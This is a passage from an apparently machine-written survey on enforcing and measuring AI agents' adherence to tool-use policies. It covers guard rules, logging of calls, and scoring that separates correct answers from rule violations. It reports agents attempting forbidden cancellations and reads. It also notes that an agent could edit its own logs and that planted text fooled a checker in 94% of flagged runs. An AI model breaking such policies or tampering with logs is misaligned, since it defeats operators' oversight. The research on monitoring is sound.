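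They also tried the guards on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50%. Asking the model to reconsider the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3%.

*NOMOS* gives the language model less freedom by having it fill in rules instead of writing code. Each rule names a tool, a condition and the policy sentence behind them, and the model must choose the condition from a list that people prepared for the domain. A program first divides the document into clauses, and the model proposes rules for each clause five times. The software checks each proposal against the list of tools and their arguments, then keeps the rules that appear in most of the five samples. At run time, the rules need no model, whereas PolicyGuard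 uses one to review each change.

The checks found many proposed rules that could not have worked as written. The table gives the number of defects among 79 airline proposals and 53 retail proposals.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
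| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

The first defect came from a requirement to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The program fixed the rule by exempting those two tools.

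Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after repairs, rejections and the removal of duplicates. Yu and colleagues also did a separate extraction run with all the checks switched off. In that run, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

A rule can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong meaning. In a telecom domain, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead banned the agent from sending a request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time it should send one. Yu and colleagues detected the mistake by replaying the rule on earlier runs without any blocking. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

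A policy may also contain clauses that never become rules. The software proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Of the 40 retail violations that occurred while the rules were in force, 21 fell under two clauses that the rules didn't cover.

### Declarative rules

In the third approach, the author writes down facts and the conclusions that follow from them, and a general-purpose solver does the reasoning. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which the conclusion comes first and its conditions follow. One of their examples denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network:

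```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

The movie rule could take a similar form:

```
violation(Call) :-
    topic(movies),
    reads(Call, documents).
```

The author doesn't have to specify the order in which to test the conditions, and a reviewer can compare each rule with the sentence it came from.

*ToolGuardian* builds its facts from a tool's description, its behaviour in a test environment and, where available, its source code. The rules use these facts first to decide whether to admit the tool at all, and later to decide whether a particular call suits the current task. The second decision also requires facts about the task, such as whether it permits network access. The program outputs each decision with tags that give the reasons for it.

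Ravindran and Deochake tested admission rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. Using evidence from descriptions and observed behaviour, the rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Their F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that are correct with the share of malicious tools caught, was 0.86. With source code as additional evidence, the rules rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. The rules for decisions during a task were right in all 20 scenarios.

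A conventional Python program and a language model, given the same facts and equivalent instructions, also reached 0.86 and 20 out of 20, so the logic language itself doesn't explain these scores. The perfect result is weak evidence because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. They read it as a sign that the code matches the specification. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions from the Python version, it wrongly allowed four of the 20 scenarios.

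They also warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". One of the harmless tools the rules rejected was a terminal controller for administrators. Its source code showed that it could run programs and capture the screen, and the rules had no exception for legitimate tools with those powers. The facts about the tool were accurate, so collecting more wouldn't have helped.

### Running the same code before the call

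If a rule needs only the proposed call and the earlier steps, the harness can check it before the tool runs. The harness executes the call only if the rule allows it, and otherwise sends the agent a message explaining the refusal. In run B of the *Jaws* example, the harness would refuse the document search at call 3, and the agent could still find the birthplace in the film database at call 4.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how turning a written policy into code affects an agent's performance on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failed runs ended with the wrong data in the database and no error from any tool. Some of these runs may not have broken a rule, since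 booking the wrong flight can also leave the wrong data without causing an error.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks, called gates, that read the database before each change. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate had blocked something. On the other tasks, the difference in success rate was small enough to be due to chance.

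They also audited the gates, counting a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution avoids the blocked call too.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 | 100% |

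The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and measuring only the overall gain would have hidden this.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might not need the gates. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which scored 61.2% without the gates and 71.6% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and they didn't replicate the result. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o mini, so the stronger model still attempted forbidden changes, but less often. It did worse with the gates on three tasks.

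These gains may not carry over to rules about sources. Blocking a forbidden cancellation can keep a task from failing, because the cancellation would damage the database that the benchmark inspects at the end. A forbidden document search doesn't change the database, so blocking it only takes information away from the agent. The agent may recover if a permitted source also has the answer. Otherwise, it can't succeed unless the benchmark accepts a statement that the question is unanswerable, as *VAKRA* does.

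Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy, even for calls that change data. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the tools already return an error for many forbidden calls. With a set of gates added, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted.

### What blocking does to the score

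If the harness refuses every call that breaks a rule, a program that applies the same rule to the executed calls will find no violations, even if the agent tries to break the rule in every run. With blocking, run B has only three executed calls, all to the film database, so it looks as compliant as run A unless the program also checks a log of refused calls.

Yu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring violations with their hand-written rules instead of the generated rules used for blocking. They also logged refusals separately. The agent in this experiment was Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model.

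| | Airline, no blocking | Airline, blocking | Retail, no blocking | Retail, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Refused attempts | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The rules seem to have changed what the agent could do but had little effect on what it tried to do. If refused attempts are counted as violations, the rates with blocking are 67% for the airline and 31% for retail, almost the same as without it. This calculation is rough, because an agent that retries a refused call is counted twice and some of the refusals were mistaken. But it suggests that the rates of completed violations alone make the agent look much better behaved than it was. A benchmark for comparing models therefore needs to count attempts, while an operator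 who wants to know what reached the database needs the number of completed violations.

The results should also report how much task success is lost, because a gate that refuses everything would produce no violations. In AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, Yu and colleagues broadened one rule to cover messages and other writes to any target the user hadn't named. Attacks that got through fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because much of the legitimate work there involves people and channels that the agent finds by reading.

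### Whether the code is right and whether the rule helps

Millstone and colleagues separate two questions that a single success rate would mix up. The first, which they call conformance, is whether the code computes the rule as stated. To test this, they wrote down the expected results for complete requests and responses and checked the software against them. They also introduced deliberate errors into the code, and the tests detected every error that changed the software's behaviour in the cases they covered.

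Millstone and colleagues tested how enforcing rules in software affects an agent's work. They ran four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. In the main comparison, all the agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt, and half of the runs also had the enforcement software. Enforcement cut the share of runs with a security failure from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share in which the agent did what the user asked also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, according to a model judge.

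Part of that loss was intended, because on twelve of the tasks the software was supposed to refuse the request or hold it for approval, and the judge counted these as not done. The tasks concentrate on cases where a rule should act, with only five in which every call should pass unchanged, so they give little indication of how often the software would interfere with ordinary work. On a stricter measure, the share of runs in which the agent did the permitted work without a security failure or a leak rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

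Whether the code matches the written policy is a separate question from whether it changes the agent's results. The *NOMOS* rule on basic economy bookings blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allows, yet the rules as a whole raised the agent's success on the airline tasks. A gate can also implement its rule correctly and change nothing, because the tool it guards already refuses forbidden calls.

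Even correct policy code can fail if other software it depends on is faulty. In Millstone and colleagues' experiment, the enforcement software added restrictions to the agent's database queries, but the simulated database misread some of the combined queries. This affected 116 runs in the main comparison, and in 65 of them the database applied a broader filter than the policy required. Excluding these runs barely changed the overall result, so the benchmark score did not reveal the fault.

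## Recording which sources the agent reached

Even correct policy code can check only recorded calls, so its result depends on where the recording happens and how much of each call it includes.

### Three places to record a call

The agent's own report may be a sentence in its answer, such as "I used only the film database", or a list that its code builds during the run, as in *VAKRA*'s submission files. Such a report is easy to collect when someone else operates the agent, but a bug can leave a call out and the agent's developer can edit the report.

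Requests and results pass through the harness, so it can record both what the agent asked for and what it got back. The harness is also the best place to record refusals, because a call denied there never reaches the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the protocol's specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

A harness log doesn't show what happens inside a tool, though. When the agent calls `search_documents`, the log records the query and the returned passages, but not which indexes the tool opened. It also misses any access that bypasses the harness, such as a connection opened by a program that the agent started. The harness's operator can alter the log, and so can the agent if it has a command line with write access to the log file, which is a reason to store the log somewhere else.

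The tool server's log can include which collection the server opened for each request it received. It doesn't include calls that were blocked before they reached the server, or what the harness did with the response. *MCP Server Observability* (2026) gives the example of a failed call that appears as a single line in the server log, which doesn't show why the agent made the call or what it did afterward.

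A server that handles calls from many agents may also be unable to identify which run a call belongs to. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions, which had tied a client's requests together. The same revision documents a convention for attaching a trace identifier to each request. If the harness does this, its log can be matched with the server's.

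A network monitor can detect connections that the harness doesn't handle. With encrypted traffic, it usually records the host but not the page or document. The July 2026 revision puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, where a gateway that handles the decrypted traffic can read it. The tool's developer can also have certain arguments, such as the name of a collection, copied into headers. But a network monitor records none of the agent's tool calls if they don't use the network, as in *VAKRA*, where the harness exchanges messages with the tools through standard input and output.

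| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | Calls that the model or its code lists | Anything left off the list | The agent or its developer |
| Harness | Requests, refusals, and results passed to the model | What tools do internally, and access outside the harness | The harness's operator, or an agent with write access |
| Tool server | Requests received and collections opened | Blocked calls, and what the model was shown | The server's operator |
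| Network | Hosts contacted, sometimes tool names | Local access, and usually the content | The network's operator |

Two logs under separate control are better evidence than either alone. If a document search appears in the server's log but not in the harness's, the harness's log is incomplete. If the search appears only in the harness's log, the difference may be harmless, because the harness may have blocked the call or answered it from a saved copy.

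But comparing the number of calls isn't enough, because the server can log two calls when the agent made only one. If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the Model Context Protocol requires the client, the program on the agent's side, to send the request again under a new identifier, and the server may have carried out both requests. A tool can also ask for more information partway through a call, and the client then repeats the call with the answer, again under a new identifier.

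### Which state of a call counts

A proposed call is a request the model wrote. If the harness or a person refuses it, the call is blocked and no tool runs. Otherwise the harness sends it to the tool. The call fails if it produces an error or gets no response, and completes if the tool returns a result. The harness then normally shows the result to the agent by adding it to the text the model reads next.

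Suppose the movie rule bans documents, and the harness prompts the user to approve each document search. The user denies the first search and approves two later ones.

| Call | Request | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_film("Jaws")` | film database | Completed, result shown |
| 2 | `search_documents("Spielberg")` | documents | Blocked by the user |
| 3 | `search_documents("Steven Spielberg")` | documents | Failed after a timeout |
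| 4 | `search_documents("Spielberg birthplace")` | documents | Completed, but the harness discarded the result as too long |
| 5 | `get_person("Steven Spielberg")` | film database | Completed, result shown |

Whether this run breaks the rule depends on what "consulting" a source means.

| Definition of consulting a source | Calls that break the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a call to it | 2, 3, 4 | Violation at call 2 |
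| The harness sends a call to it | 3, 4 | Violation at call 3 |
| A call to it completes | 4 | Violation at call 4 |
| The agent is shown a result from it | None | Pass |

Each definition covers a subset of the calls covered by the one above it, so moving down the table can lower a violation rate but never raise it. Two benchmarks that use different rows could therefore report different rates for the same runs.

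Which definition to use depends on the purpose of the check. A comparison of models should count attempts, so it needs the first definition. The owner of confidential files would want to know about every search that ran, even if the agent never saw the result. A test of whether an agent can answer without the documents should count the calls whose results the agent saw. A log that keeps the state of every call supports all three uses, but a log of only completed calls can't support the comparison of models.

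Failed calls are the hardest to classify. A request for a tool that doesn't exist touches no source, but a search may time out after it has read the collection. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool or a malformed request, from errors during a tool's execution, such as a failed API or an invalid date. Neither category shows whether the tool opened the source, but the server's log might.

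Error messages can also carry information. A message such as "3 memos mention Spielberg, access denied" would reveal something about the memos even though the call failed. The specification recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request, and allows them to pass on protocol errors too. The log therefore needs the text of any error that the agent saw.

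### One call, several sources

The definition of adherence assigned each call a single source, $s(c_i)$. Some calls reach several, so a more general version uses the set $S(c_i)$ of all sources that call $c_i$ reached. The run adheres if and only if

$$S(c_i) \cap F(q) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

For `get_person`, $S$ still contains only the film database. For other tools, the harness can't always work out $S$ from the tool's name and arguments.

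A search tool that queries the published reviews and the studio memos together may return only reviews. Labels on the returned passages would then not show that the tool searched the memos, so the log should also list the collections searched. A check of a rule about access would use this list, and a check of a rule about what the agent saw would use the labels.

A sub-agent is another agent that the first one calls to do part of the work. The first agent's trace may contain only `ask_researcher("Where was Spielberg born?")` and the reply, while the sub-agent made ten calls of its own. If $D(c)$ is the set of sources that call $c$ reached directly, then

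$$S(c) = D(c) \cup \bigcup_{c' \in \text{children}(c)} S(c'),$$

where the children of $c$ are the calls that the sub-agent made while handling it. To compute this, the checker needs the sub-agent's trace, with each entry linked to the call that started it. A sub-agent hosted by another company may provide only its reply.

If the harness saved a document from an earlier run, it can give the agent that copy without contacting the server, so the server's log has no record of the access. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol responses to requests to read a resource, such as a file, have included a time limit for reusing them and a setting for whether shared intermediaries may store them. Any saved copy should keep the label of its original source, and the run's log should record that the agent received a copy. Otherwise a checker might attribute the document to the cache instead of the document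 collection.

Resources can also reach the agent through an ordinary tool call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool may return a link to a file or include the file's contents in its result. If the client follows the link, it sends a request to read a resource, and a log of only tool calls would omit that request. If the contents are in the result, the log must include the file's address as well as the tool's name. Whether unrequested contents break a rule is a separate question.

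Code tools are the most difficult case because one call can run a whole program. Consider this call:

`run_python("summarise_folder('film_data')")`

You can't tell from the argument how many files the folder contained or whether the function also fetched data from a website, because that depends on the function's code and on what was in the folder at the time. The operating system or the sandbox (the closed environment in which the code runs) therefore has to log the files that the program opened and the hosts it contacted, including access by any other programs it started. Each log entry also has to be linked to the tool call that caused it.

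Even this log requires interpretation. Programs open many files just to start up, so the checker needs a list of the paths and hosts that belong to each source. If one host serves both permitted and forbidden pages, the log has to include the address of each page. Opening a file also doesn't prove that its contents reached the agent, because the program may have printed only a count.

When $S(c)$ is only partly known, a checker that can return only "pass" or "violation" will sometimes do so without enough evidence. To avoid this, let $S^-(c)$ be the set of sources that the call reached according to the log, and $S^+(c)$ the set that it could have reached. The run breaks the rule if any $S^-(c_i)$ contains a forbidden source, and passes if no $S^+(c_i)$ does. Otherwise, the verdict is undetermined.

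Suppose the sandbox for `run_python` holds the reviews and the memos, has no network access and keeps no log of opened files. Then $S^-$ is empty and $S^+$ contains both collections, so the check returns an undetermined verdict for a ban on memos. If the operator removes the memos from the sandbox before the run, $S^+$ contains only the reviews and the call passes. The operator has less to record when a tool can reach fewer sources.

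### A minimal record and current standards

OpenTelemetry is the main open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and named fields. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of OpenTelemetry, defines the fields for model calls, tool calls and searches. The table compares the minimum information needed for a forbidden-source check with these fields and with the contents of Model Context Protocol messages.

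| Field | Purpose | OpenTelemetry | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and question | Selects $F(q)$ | Conversation identifier, if available | No dedicated field |
| Call identifier and position | Links results to calls and locates a violation | Call identifier, recommended if available; start time | Request identifier, new for each retry |
| Parent call | Links a sub-agent's calls to the run | Parent span | Trace identifier, optional |
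| Server and tool | Identifies the source | Tool name, recommended | Tool name, which should be unique within a server |
| Arguments that select a source | Tells reviews from memos | Off by default | In the request |
| State | Applies the chosen definition of consulting | Error type; no dedicated field for blocking | Result or error; nothing for a call blocked in the harness |
| Sources reached | Compared with $F(q)$ | On search spans, not on tool spans | Addresses of linked or included resources |
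| Content shown to the agent | Tests for exposure | Chat history, off by default | No record of what the model read |
| End of run and number of calls | Reveals a log that was cut short | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

The server and the tool need separate entries because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol suggests adding a prefix to tell them apart, and warns against using a server's self-reported name for this, since two servers may report the same one. An argument may be an opaque code. If `open_collection("memos")` returns `col_7f3`, a later call to `search("col_7f3", "Jaws")` doesn't mention the memos, so the checker has to look up what the code stands for.

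Guessing a source from a tool's name is unreliable. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords in tool names to classify tools by type of action, rather than by source, and the results matched a person's classification for 47 of 54 names. In an earlier version, the keyword "ack", meant to find approvals, also matched unrelated Slack tools. The harness's operator can avoid such errors by assigning each tool's source before the run. Descriptions supplied by the server can substitute for this only if the operator trusts the server. The protocol requires clients to treat tool annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted.

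Using the call identifier protects a source check from misleading text in results. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a payment recipient if the name had appeared earlier in what looked like an account record. When they planted one such line in text the agent could read, the verdict reversed on 94% of 403 flagged banking runs. When they accepted only records returned by a lookup the agent had made, no verdict changed. A source check should likewise take a passage's source from the call that returned it, even if the passage begins with "Source: film database".

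With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the film agent's document search would produce a span with the tool's name. That is enough to check the movie rule if the tool reads only documents, but not if the tool is `search(collection, query)`, because arguments aren't recorded by default. Search spans are more useful because they have a field for the data source, which OpenTelemetry defines broadly enough to include databases, document collections and websites. But a tool that reads a collection may not produce a search span. Tool spans have no standard fields for the files or hosts that a code tool reached.

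The defaults leave out arguments and results because these can be sensitive or very large. A source check rarely needs all of them, so an operator could store `collection = "memos"` and the identifiers of the returned documents, and discard the query and the text.

These conventions may still change. According to Greptime (2026), the fields for the Model Context Protocol first appeared in version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, and the search span in version 1.40. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release as of August 21. A checker should therefore record which version its logs follow.

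The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to clients. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that the feature will work for at least another twelve months, but under the revision servers may send these messages only for requests that opt in. Developers using the protocol's Python toolkit now use Python's ordinary logging instead. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* gives the example of a bookshop tool that logs "Searching for 'dune'", which doesn't name the catalogue it searched. The toolkit also creates an OpenTelemetry span for every incoming message, but Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry* notes that the spans aren't sent anywhere until the operator installs an exporter.

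Checking a ban on sources requires recording fewer fields than checking rules about time or approval, for which Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields per event.

### What replay can confirm

*VAKRA* reruns submitted calls to get the results that the files leave out. Rerunning a call can also show whether it returns the claimed result, and can add detail about what a code tool did. For example, if the original log records a `run_python` call but not the files it opened, an operator can rerun the code in an identical sandbox that logs file access.

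Replay works only if the tools and their data behave as they did the first time. A website may have changed, and a call that books a flight would book another one unless the operator first restores the database. The server must also be configured correctly. Naik and colleagues warn that a *VAKRA* server started with an unknown domain name may fail silently or return empty results. On such a server, replaying a successful document search could make it look as if the search had found nothing.

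Replay also can't recover the original state of a call. In the trace above, call 3 timed out, but the same search might succeed on replay. The user blocked call 2 during the run, but it would return passages on replay. So the log has to record these states when they occur.

As with *VAKRA*'s submissions, replaying the log can't reveal a call that is missing from it, even if the tools behave exactly as they did in the original run. An answer that the replayed results don't support may suggest a missing call, but the model may also have known the answer from training. Running the agent again is inconclusive too, because it may choose different calls. The document server's own log could show whether a call is missing if it covers the whole run and identifies which agent made each request.

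## Scoring adherence apart from the answer

A program checks the trace for whether a run broke the rule, and a separate test checks whether the answer was right, so each run has one of four outcomes. The table illustrates them with the *Jaws* question, assuming that Spielberg's birthplace is in the film database and that the rule bans documents.

| Answer | Rule | Example | What it tells the developer |
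|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Finds "Cincinnati" in the film database | The agent can do the task within the rule |
| Right | Broken | Finds "Cincinnati" in the documents | The agent can do the task, but perhaps only by breaking the rule |
| Wrong | Kept | Reads the wrong field in the film database and answers "Phoenix" | The agent needs to get better at the task, and stricter controls won't help |
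| Wrong | Broken | Searches the documents and misreads a passage | The agent has two faults, and fixing one may leave the other |

If a developer trains an agent on a score based only on answers, training also rewards any rule violation that accompanies a correct answer. Toloka's *TAU-bench extension*, a blog post from a company that builds such tests, gives this as a reason to distrust a benchmark as training data when its scoring fails to penalize violations.

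An agent that follows the rules can also fail because the benchmark is wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a search for such cases among failed runs on an airline benchmark. Two language models read the transcript, the policy and the answer key for each failure. They attributed the failure to the benchmark only if the agent had complied with the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer. A developer can't sort failures this way without checking whether the agent followed the policy.

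The harm from unauthorised access doesn't depend on the answer either. If the forbidden documents are personnel files, for example, once the harness passes a page to the model, that page may also be in the run's logs and on the servers of the company that hosts the model, even if the final answer is wrong.

### Four measures and an example

For run $i$ of $n$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the trace breaks the rule at least once and 0 otherwise. Then

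$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum a_i \\
\text{violation rate} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum v_i \\
\text{success under policy} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum a_i(1 - v_i) \\
\text{violation rate among correct runs} &= \frac{\sum a_i v_i}{\sum a_i}
\end{aligned}$$

The table applies these measures to three invented agents, each with one run on the same 100 tasks. Agent C does nothing at all.

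| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, rule kept | 35 | 42 | 0 |
| Right answer, rule broken | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, rule kept | 25 | 48 | 100 |
| Wrong answer, rule broken | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | 60% | 45% | 0% |
| **Violation rate** | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| **Success under policy** | 35% | 42% | 0% |
| **Violation rate among correct runs** | 41.7% | 6.7% | Undefined |

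Accuracy ranks A first, while success under policy ranks B first. The violation rate ranks C first, although C is useless, so it can't stand alone as a measure of a good agent. (On a real benchmark of this size, B's lead of 42 to 35 could easily be due to chance. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 20 percentage points.)

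Accuracy and the violation rate together still don't determine success under policy, because they don't show how often a right answer and a breach occur in the same run. If accuracy is $a$ and the violation rate is $v$, success under policy can be anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\, a - v) \;\le\; \text{success under policy} \;\le\; \min(a,\, 1 - v).$$

For agent A, this range is 20% to 60%. A benchmark that publishes the four counts avoids the problem because readers can calculate every measure from them.

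Rankings of real agents can change in the same way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi K2 Thinking in 61%. When only successes without a procedural violation counted, Kimi led with 27% to Mistral's 16%. GPT-5 was first on both measures, but its score fell from 79% to 58%.

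Cao and colleagues count much more than forbidden calls as violations, including misstating the policy, misreporting data and leaving a customer's question unanswered. GPT-5 was the judge, so it also graded its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 successful airline runs the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags for GPT-5 and Kimi and 95% for Mistral. This review couldn't reveal violations the judge had missed.

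It is unclear whether the two models would also change places if only forbidden actions counted. The judge found that Mistral's actions complied with the policy in 50% of retail runs and Kimi's in 73%. The range above then puts Mistral's success under policy between 18% and 50%, and Kimi's between 34% and 61%. These ranges overlap, so either model could be ahead.

### Scoring by the final state of the database

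τ-bench and τ²-bench come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run on τ²-bench's airline or retail tasks succeeds if it passes two rule-based tests. One examines the database after the conversation, and the other checks whether the agent gave the customer all the required information.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists three other criteria a task can use: certain conditions in the final state, certain calls in the trace, or a conversation that fits a plain-language description. Its telecom tasks check only the final state, for instance whether the customer's phone service is connected.

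Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight, but the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The task's author has worked this out in advance, so the target database still contains the booking. If the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, the booking's status no longer matches the target and the run fails. The scoring program needs no code for the cancellation rule because the target state already reflects it.

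Final-state scoring works well for forbidden changes. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, for 2,160 runs in total. Two annotators labelled a sample of 120 runs and found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should not have made. Final-state scoring failed all 11. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, passed six of the 11 as the judge without the document. With the document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

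Forbidden reading is different because it leaves no mark on the database. Let $E_0$ be the initial state of the database and $w_1, \dots, w_m$ the calls in the run that change it, in order. The final state is

$$E_{\text{final}} = w_m(\cdots w_2(w_1(E_0))\cdots).$$

Read-only calls don't appear in this expression. Two runs that make the same changes end in the same state, no matter how many records each one opened. In τ²-bench, six of the agent's twelve airline tools and six of its thirteen retail tools are read-only.

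An airline agent could therefore open a stranger's reservation, realise its mistake, handle its own customer's request correctly and get full marks. If reading the wrong record leads the agent to make a wrong change or give wrong information, the run may fail. But the program detects only that later error, and would give the same result if the agent had made it without opening the record.

Requiring certain calls in the trace wouldn't help. As Barres and colleagues describe this criterion, the program checks that the trace includes every call in the reference solution, so it can detect a missing call but not an extra one. Final-state scoring also misses some improper changes, such as when the agent skips the required checks but the change happens to be allowed. Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of state-changing calls were hidden violations of this kind.

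Im's annotators labelled task success and policy compliance separately, so their labels can be used to test whether final-state scoring measures both. With the sample weighted to represent all the runs, final-state scoring matched the annotators' labels for task success in 81.8% of cases. For compliance it matched in only 65.3%, less than the 68.8% that would result from labelling every run compliant.

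However, the compliance labels are less reliable than the others. The two annotators, one of whom was Im, agreed on compliance in only 74% of runs before they settled their differences. They also judged compliance by the final state, ignoring missteps the agent later corrected. That should have favoured final-state scoring, yet final-state scoring did no better than a rule that marks every run compliant.

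The same gap exists in newer tasks where rules about sources would be natural. In March 2026, Sierra released τ-Knowledge, in which agents search a large collection of internal company documents. It still scores tasks by the final database state, so an agent that opened an off-limits document but reached the right result would pass.

### Completion under policy in ST-WebAgentBench

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) scores task completion and rule-keeping separately, then combines them. It has 375 tasks for agents that operate websites, set in the software-development platform GitLab, a shop's administration pages and the customer-management system SuiteCRM. The tasks come with 3,057 policy instances, each applying a rule to a particular task. Some require the agent to ask before deleting a record, while others forbid it to invent data or to leave the part of the site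 where it is authorised to work.

The last kind is close to a forbidden-source rule. The policy lists forbidden addresses, and a program compares them with the address of the page the agent is on. For rules about consent, a program checks that the agent's message to the user matches a required wording, allowing small differences.

For each task $t$, let $C_t$ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let $V_d^t$ be the number of violations in category $d$, of which there are six. Completion under policy is

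$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_d V_d^t = 0\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is success under policy with several rules instead of one.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed under policy | Completions lost to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 41% |
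| WorkArena Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On average, about three in eight completed tasks involved at least one violation. These results are old, though. *ST-WebAgentBench* first appeared in October 2024, and all three agents use GPT-4o, released a few months earlier. Levy and colleagues did not test the commercial agents that operate a computer directly, so the figures are better evidence of how much the two measures can differ than of how current agents behave.

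WebVoyager lost the smallest share of its completions, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the agent seldom reaching the pages where the policies apply, rather than to caution. Agents also rarely triggered the rules about where they may go, although these are the largest group, with 1,120 of the 3,057 policy instances. Levy and colleagues suspect that such rules mostly matter late in long tasks, a stage the agents seldom reached. About 70% of the violations concerned consent or strict execution, a category that includes invented data. The benchmark's results therefore give little evidence about how well agents obey restrictions on sources.

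A violation rate also depends on how often the tasks give the agent a reason to break a rule. In Im's runs without added safeguards, the same two models made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. Im suggests the retail rate is lower because few retail tasks require a refusal. A low rate means more when the benchmark also reports how many runs gave the agent a reason to use the forbidden source.

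The number of rules matters too. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on those with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints at once. But some decline is inevitable, because every added rule is another chance to fail. If an agent that completes a task breaks each rule independently with probability $p$, its completion under policy with $m$ rules is

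$$C(1-p)^m,$$

where $C$ is its raw completion rate. With $p$ at 12.6%, going from one rule to eight would reduce 18.2% to 7.1% even if the agent were no worse at keeping any single rule. Real violations aren't independent, so this doesn't refute their explanation, but the fall alone doesn't establish it. Violation rates for each rule, at different numbers of rules, would be a better test.

### One score or several

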